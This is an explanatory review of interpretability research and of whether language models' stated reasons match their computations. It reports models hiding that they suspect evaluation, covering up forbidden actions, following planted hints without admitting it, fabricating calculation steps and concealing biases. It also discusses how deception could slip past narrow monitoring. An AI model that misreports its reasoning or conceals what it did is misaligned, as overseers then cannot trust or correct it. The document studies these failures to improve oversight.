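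The usual method treats the attention shares as fixed for the prompt to keep the arrows simple. As Friedman and colleagues point out, the graph then can't explain why a head attended to one token instead of another. In the Twitter example, nearly all the suppression comes from a shift in attention. A graph with fixed attention would show a weak arrow from "://" but not that "twitter" had weakened it. Friedman and colleagues mention a 2025 extension by Kamath and colleagues that adds the causes of attention to the graph.

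Labelling the features also takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a program that groups and labels them automatically, tested on one model and 15 reference graphs. The program does not use information about where in the network and the prompt a feature is active, or how strongly features affect each other, so for now its labels are a first draft for a person to check.

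In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Haiku was a big step up from GPT-2 small, but several generations of models have followed it.

### What works on the largest models

Methods used on more recent production models mostly produce descriptions instead of rules. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain.

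Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The texts indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without mentioning this in its answers, and the researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. Such a belief could be an important part of the reason for a decision, but "the model believes this is a test" isn't a rule for what the model does in tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward texts for being faithful.

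A tool called the Jacobian lens lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. In the Lyon example, the lens might list "France", which would be useful evidence that the model had identified the country. The lens is more limited than an attribution graph because it doesn't connect the concept to the answer.

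| Work | What it provides | Models studied |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Number patterns for single units | Four open models, up to Llama3-70B |
| Friedman and colleagues | Word patterns that promote or suppress a feature | GPT-2 small |
| Sovrano and colleagues | Conditions under which losing a unit changes the answer | Three open models, up to 7 billion parameters |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Graphs of the features behind single outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
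| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Text describing activations | Three Claude models, up to Opus 4.6 |

Nobody appears to have extracted and tested a set of decision rules that covers more than a small part of what a current frontier model does. Cammarata's claims about single units extend to open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but describing each unit does not yet explain how the units together produce a decision.

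Two leading teams have also moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models are thinking at other levels of abstraction.

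Lindsey argues mostly from urgency. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may leave out more. An investigator may learn more from one well-tested fact about what the model believed than from thousands of rules about single units.

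Units may still prove useful for such work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected units by what activates them and what they add to the output. The units usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

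Those tests used open models, because all these methods need access to a model's activations and often its weights. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the recent findings about units hold for models whose design is secret. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and those they grant access, can check this for their strongest models.

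## Asking a language model for its own reasons

Someone with no access to a model's weights or activations can still ask it why it made a decision. A chatbot that has refused a loan will give a rule when asked, perhaps that it refuses anyone with a revolving burden above 63. Asking is by far the easiest way to get a rule-level explanation, and it works on any model that can hold a conversation.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model reads its own earlier text as it writes each new word. Many researchers treat this text as a view of how the model works. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 38% of the medical AI papers it examined (16 of 42) and 63% of those on autonomous systems (17 of 27) treated it as a way to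 make models interpretable.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and traced its answer, 95, with an attribution graph. Two pathways ran side by side:

- One estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other fixed the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

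Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two pathways together give the right answer.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum on its own.

The researchers also tested the last-digit feature in an unrelated text. The feature is active when Haiku predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The account is still incomplete, since attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

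Treated as a decision rule, carrying has excellent fidelity, because it gives the same answer as Haiku for every sum that Haiku gets right. Even a wrong answer might not show that Haiku used a different method. If the size pathway had estimated 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also what a person gets by forgetting to carry.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever weights produced right answers, so nothing required its explanation to match its method. The network that wrote the *Frogger* rationales had learned to explain in much the same way, from players' remarks.

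### Reasoning backwards

Written reasoning can also be a poor guide when it comes before the answer. In one of three cases that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it really computing the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation.

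In the third case, the user asked Haiku to multiply that cosine by 5 and mentioned having got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed Haiku working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get the cosine, and suppressing the features involved made 0.8 less likely. Haiku's written steps look like a calculation that independently confirmed the user's answer.

The researchers also varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Haiku's written reasoning always ended at the suggested answer, while in the square root problem it always gave 8 as the square root of 64. This last check requires only the ability to ask the model questions.

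### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues ran the first well-known tests of this kind in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When they trained a model in a way that increased its use of hints, the model mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

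These figures come from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. The procedure was:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning admits using the hint.

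The 498 questions came from two tests, one of general academic knowledge and one of graduate-level science. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, which Young judged in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a mere mention was not enough. In the second, a program counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as an admission and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

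| Hint | Cases | Admitted, according to Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
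| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rates depend heavily on how an admission is defined. The professor hint has the highest rate in the last column and the second lowest in the one before it, presumably because models often mentioned the professor without saying that the professor's opinion had determined their answer. Sonnet 4's rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

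DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its rate in the Anthropic study. The two numbers aren't comparable enough to show progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge probably used a broader definition, and the model may have changed between the studies.

The hint may not have caused some of these switches, because a model can change its answer for other reasons. A sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and models still switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If a similar number switched by chance in the other conditions, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, and in those cases a model reasoning honestly would not have given the hint as a reason.

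Young also searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select one answer, so there was little reason for the answer to mention the hint again. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will miss most mentions of the hint.

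### Leaving something out or making it up

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, in reply to the hint experiments, that a chain of thought that omits a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since what it does contain may still be accurate. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes an even less demanding standard. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that a model uses for work with many steps, and asking whether it contains enough for developers to monitor the model.

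*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates these issues more precisely. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. Faithful reasoning has three properties:

- It is sufficient if the answer can be predicted from C.
- It is complete if C contains everything in P that affected the answer. In symbols, I(A; P | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once you know C, the prompt gives you no further information about the answer.
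- It is necessary if changing C changes the answer.

A chain of thought can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model writes out an applicant's debts, adds them up and refuses the loan because of the total, but would have approved an applicant with the same total and a different name. The sum is necessary, since a smaller total would have changed the decision, but the reasoning is incomplete because it leaves out the name.

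### When the written steps carry the answer

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer early. The tests used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The complete reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, so on those the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

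Writing out steps raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%. Replacing the steps with rows of dots gave no such gain, so the benefit didn't come just from having more time to compute. On a test of logical reasoning, accuracy was 42% without the steps and 43% with them, but the steps often changed the answer, so a model can depend on its written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't help.

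Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that had led to right answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For example, if a solution said that 3 boxes of 4 apples make 12 apples, they might change the 12 to 17. They then counted how often the error led to a wrong answer. Their main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model.

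| Test | Accuracy without changes | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more often the altered step determined the answer. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to difficulty and almost none to the type of error. That looks too strong, because on the hard set's multistep arithmetic, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while misleading sentences did so less than 25% of the time. Difficulty still matters when the type of error is the same, since altered numbers rarely led to wrong answers in the easy maths problems.

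They also conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A model that recovers from a planted error goes on to write more steps, and those steps may produce the right answer. The experiment does show that a reader can't assume each written step feeds into the next. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives an example in which a model works out the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the mistake.

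*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds that a model can depend on its written steps and still do part of the computation elsewhere. Tasks also become easier as models improve, so a newer model may not need to write out its steps for a problem that forced a 2023 model to do so.

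### Explanations that help people predict

Hint tests become less useful as hints stop changing models' answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The study used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair usually differed in one or two details.

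Five other models acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, scores 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. But 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them.

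Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These replacements helped slightly less. For the GPT-5 family, they scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The gap appeared in all five families, which is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. Still, the replacements gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit to an observer comes from a sensible account of the case, which any capable model could have written.

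### Training a model to report its own rule

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to be real introspection, because language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. The addition case fits this argument, but experiments with planted preferences suggest that the argument is too broad.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, picks washing machines by five attributes, including noise and price. Each attribute has a hidden weight, and the right choice is the machine with the higher score:

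score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where *x* is an attribute scaled from 0 to 1 and *p* is its weight. Suppose noise has a weight of −0.8, price has −0.3 and the others don't matter. A machine with a noise of 0.5 and a price of 0.2 scores −0.46, and one with 0.2 and 0.6 scores −0.34, so Gregor takes the quieter one.

The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and the training data contained only choices. Atkinson and colleagues then asked the model in a new conversation to state the weights, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. Early in training, Qwen3-32B already chose well, but the correlation between its reported weights and the inferred ones was only about 0.25. Later the correlation reached 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about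 as well, but their reported weights tended to correlate negatively with the inferred ones.

The accurate reports seem to depend on where the model stores the preferences. In the later version of Qwen3-32B, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. Qwen3-14B normally reported badly, but it did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

They also compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with the parts that mattered for reporting, in 32 pairs of models that chose equally well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. The difference supports the idea that an accurate report draws on the same stored preference as the choice.

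Training a model directly on reports about itself also makes those reports more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o was trained to report preference weights that researchers had given it. Its reports about preferences they had not given it also improved, and their correlation with its choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own workings, including which words decided an output, did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same workings.

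These findings concern simple rules that researchers could check against behaviour. A model that reports five weights correctly may still say it carries digits when it adds, even if it computes the sum another way. If a lender's model hasn't been trained to report its reasons accurately, or nobody has tested its reports, an applicant has no particular reason to trust its explanation for refusing a loan.

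### Checks that need no access to the network

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant with a burden of 70 and says the reason is that her burden is above 63. Anyone who can resubmit the application can test this:

1. Submit it unchanged several times, each time in a new conversation, to see how often the decision varies by itself. Keep the request for reasons the same, because asking for an explanation can affect the decision.
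2. Lower the burden to 60 and leave everything else alone. If the model still refuses, the stated rule is wrong or she also fails some other condition.
3. Make an irrelevant change in the same part of the application.
4. Restore the burden and change something the model didn't mention, such as the applicant's name or the tone of her letter.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows why the third step matters. Rastogi asked small open models to choose between several films or people, and asked what was missing from the profile of one they rejected. In one case, the reason Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct output for rejecting a film was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. The model chose that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death, but not when he added an unrelated sentence.

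The overall results were much less clear. In one group of three models, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice outnumbered cases where only the unrelated sentence did by 3.57 to 1. Three other models showed no significant difference. In a version with six options, an unrelated sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the rejected profile than to one the model hadn't mentioned. So a changed decision after step 2 may only mean that the edit drew attention to the rejected profile. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was already in the profile.

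You can also ask the model what change would reverse its decision, then make that change to test the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much better at proposing changes that reversed their decisions.

The fourth step can expose a reason that the explanation leaves out. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

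In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. One model proposes attributes that might affect the decision, another program writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and a statistical test checks whether the decisions change. They count an attribute as unmentioned if the model being tested cites it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

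On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points.

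In a test where the researchers planted secret biases in a model, the method found 85% of them. It can't find a bias that nobody thinks to propose, and detecting small biases takes many applications. With only 20 applications, a shift of 3.7 percentage points would change fewer than one decision on balance.

Even a careful reader with thousands of applications learns only which conditions affect the decision, not how the model combines them. Haiku's account of carrying would pass these checks, because changing 36 to 37 should change the answer to 96, just as someone who carries would expect. The two pathways showed up only in the attribution graph.

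## Training a network whose workings can be read

One way to avoid a mismatch like the one in Haiku's addition is to build a model with readable working parts, so that the explanation is the computation itself, as it was with MYCIN's rules.

### Rudin's case for rule lists

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell whether her case is one of them.

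Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple surrogate to COMPAS, found that the surrogate depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the surrogate could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. The debt rule and the history rule had the same problem.

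A program called CORELS produced this alternative from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

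The CORELS list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, and a defendant can check every fact on it in a minute. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of its forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

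If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of cases to be worth adding. Finding the best possible list is very hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute. Unlike a surrogate, the list is trained on what defendants did.

Rudin also suggests that accurate readable models might be common, because a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a readable one. The existence of so many different models with similar accuracy also makes surrogates unreliable.

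COMPAS is a weaker example than it looks, because human experts designed it and, according to Rudin, it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy didn't improve accuracy, but it isn't evidence about neural networks. The credit data from FICO's contest are a better test. Rudin reports that readable models did as well on them as opaque ones. However, IBM's two rules were about two percentage points less accurate than the best model, so a very short rule set can still be somewhat less accurate.

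Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems easy to defend, because a company would at least have to try a readable model.

### Images and language

Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images. To the usual objection that nobody can write a short rule list that recognises a bird or answers a letter, she responds with networks that compare parts of a photo with parts of training photos. Such a network might call a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. It adds up the weighted similarities and picks the species with the highest total, and its accuracy is close to that of the ordinary network it came from. People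 can read how the final sum determines the species, but the layers that compute how similar two throats are remain as opaque as in the ordinary network.

For language, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that readable models were long limited to simple forms that could not handle complex tasks. The most ambitious recent attempt to change this is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts and inserted a layer of concepts just before the model's output. The score of each possible next word is then an exact sum:

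score = contributions of the concepts + remainder.

In an invented example, the word "loan" gets 3.1 from "consumer credit", 0.9 from "formal letters" and 0.4 from the remainder, for a total of 4.4.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it fell further behind, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five other models. Some of that gap is probably due to Steerling-8B being trained with less computing power. In smaller training runs, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale.

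But only the last step of Steerling-8B is readable. The sum shows which concepts favoured a word, but not how the rest of the network arrived at them. The layer also includes components that nobody has named. Even a named concept can carry extra information, and Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A regulator checking a lender's model would look for this kind of hidden information about gender.

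So Rudin's argument is well supported for tables with meaningful columns, where a company that wants to use an opaque model should have to show what it gains by doing so. For language, the reply still holds, because no fully readable model performs comparably to ordinary ones.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000.

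In an ordinary (dense) network, a unit can take input from thousands of others, and one concept may be spread across many of them. A unit with only a few connections can't easily use a concept spread that widely, so training pushes the model to keep each concept in one place.

The team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they did the following:

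1. Give every node a switch. A node is a single unit or one of the channels through which layers and attention heads pass numbers.
2. When a switch is off, freeze that node at its average activation over the training text.
3. Train the switches to keep the model accurate on the task with as few nodes on as possible.
4. Count the edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

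The circuits had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

### How the model closes a string

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

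First, two units in the earliest MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either type of mark, so it detects where the string begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

Then an attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the current position. A positive value favours a double mark, and a negative value a single one. Suppose the type is 1 for double and −1 for single, and the opening mark gets 90% of the attention. The head then passes on about 0.9 after a double mark and about −0.9 after a single one.

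This is the decision rule "find the mark that opened the string and close with the same type". A reader can trace each step to particular weights, which was impossible for the tic-tac-toe network.

To see whether a circuit was sufficient for a task, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside it, and the model could still do the task. To see whether the circuit was necessary, they froze only the circuit, and the model did much worse.

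Their most convincing test came from another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should fail on long lists. It did, even with no nodes frozen, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also fooled the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

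### A circuit that the model doesn't use

The freezing tests are weaker evidence than the bracket predictions. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which a male name should lead to the word "is" and a female name to "when". The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

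Pruning can therefore create a mechanism by choosing which parts of a network to freeze. In another of Drori's tests, the model chose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The training examples for the pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by detecting the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Pruning often found that circuit, which fails whenever both people have the same gender. The original model got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut.

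Drori froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results therefore don't refute the string circuit. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass a stricter test that sets the frozen nodes to any value they take in ordinary text.

### A condition for each weight

A circuit covers one task, and the same weight may do something else in another task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a short condition that predicts, in any text, when a weight matters. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose 100 conditions as short Python functions. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

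To score a condition, they switched the weight on only where the condition holds, then only where it doesn't. Suppose the model's loss is 2.3400 normally and 2.3410 without the weight. If the loss is 2.3401 with the weight on only where the condition holds, using the weight there recovers 90% of its effect. If the loss is 2.3409 with the weight on only where the condition doesn't hold, using it there recovers 10%. A condition passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the condition holds for no more than half of the text.

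On text the language model had not seen, up to 20% to 30% of high-impact weights in the sparse models had a condition that passed, compared with 0% to 3% in the dense models. A high-impact weight is, roughly, one whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001. These are percentages of weights, so they don't mean that researchers can explain 20% to 30% of a sparse model's decisions. The dense figure is based on very few weights, because hardly any single weight in a dense model has that large an effect.

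The rates for all nonzero weights are lower, especially when a condition has to pass reliably across ten separate samples of text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters have an explanation if you count those that are zero, which do nothing. That is true but of little use to a reader, who needs to understand the nonzero weights.

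A passing condition, such as "the word is 'import' or 'from'", also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Most of the conditions are simple checks on one token, but some weights need more context. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best condition limited to the current token scored −0.98. When conditions could also check up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The true share of weights with a readable condition may therefore be higher than the table suggests.

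### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

Part of the problem is that AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't fit this pattern. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close the gap.

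Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and easier to read. Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, however, keeping the circuits readable was difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

Limiting how many units are active at once may take less computation. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 units in each MLP layer could be active for any token. They had a language model describe each unit and then use the description to predict when the unit would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model of equal ability and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the dense one, and nobody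 knows yet whether the method works beyond simple stories.

### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Since sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation and also rewards matching the dense model's output when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

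In a test with four-layer models, researchers gave a sparse model and a dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model to its value for a single quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The same kind of change had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

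This is a promising start, but a coupled sparse model is still a surrogate, so Rudin's objection applies even though the model's activations, as well as its outputs, are tied to the original's. Suppose a lender's dense model refuses people mostly because of debt and occasionally because of their names. A sparse model coupled to it that learned only the debt rule would agree with it on almost every applicant, and training would barely penalise the difference. An auditor examining the sparse model would find a clean circuit for debt and nothing about names.

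The two models could also reach the same answers by different steps. Training covers only computations that switch between the models once, although a four-layer model with eight places to switch allows far more combinations. The quotation-mark test doesn't rule this out, because a change that merely favours single marks would have the same effect on the output. Using the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake, then finding that mistake in the dense model, would be more convincing. The failure on long lists is encouraging because dense models made the same mistake without any coupling.

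An auditor who reads a pruned circuit also faces Drori's problem. The circuit may misdescribe the sparse model, which may in turn misdescribe the dense one.

Gao and colleagues suggest coupling a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception. This would save a great deal of computing power, but someone has to choose the examples, and a model that deceives people in a way the examples don't cover could look harmless.

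Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense model's weight matrix *W* as the product of two sparse matrices, *W* ≈ *AB*, instead of training a second model. They treat each connection between *A* and *B* as a unit they can switch off. This worked for a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and, after some further training, for all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The product is still an approximation, but because it starts from the dense model's own weights, it is less likely to work by a different method.

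Usable units may not require special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP units of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they used these units directly to trace circuits.

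## Testing stated reasons on the people who receive them

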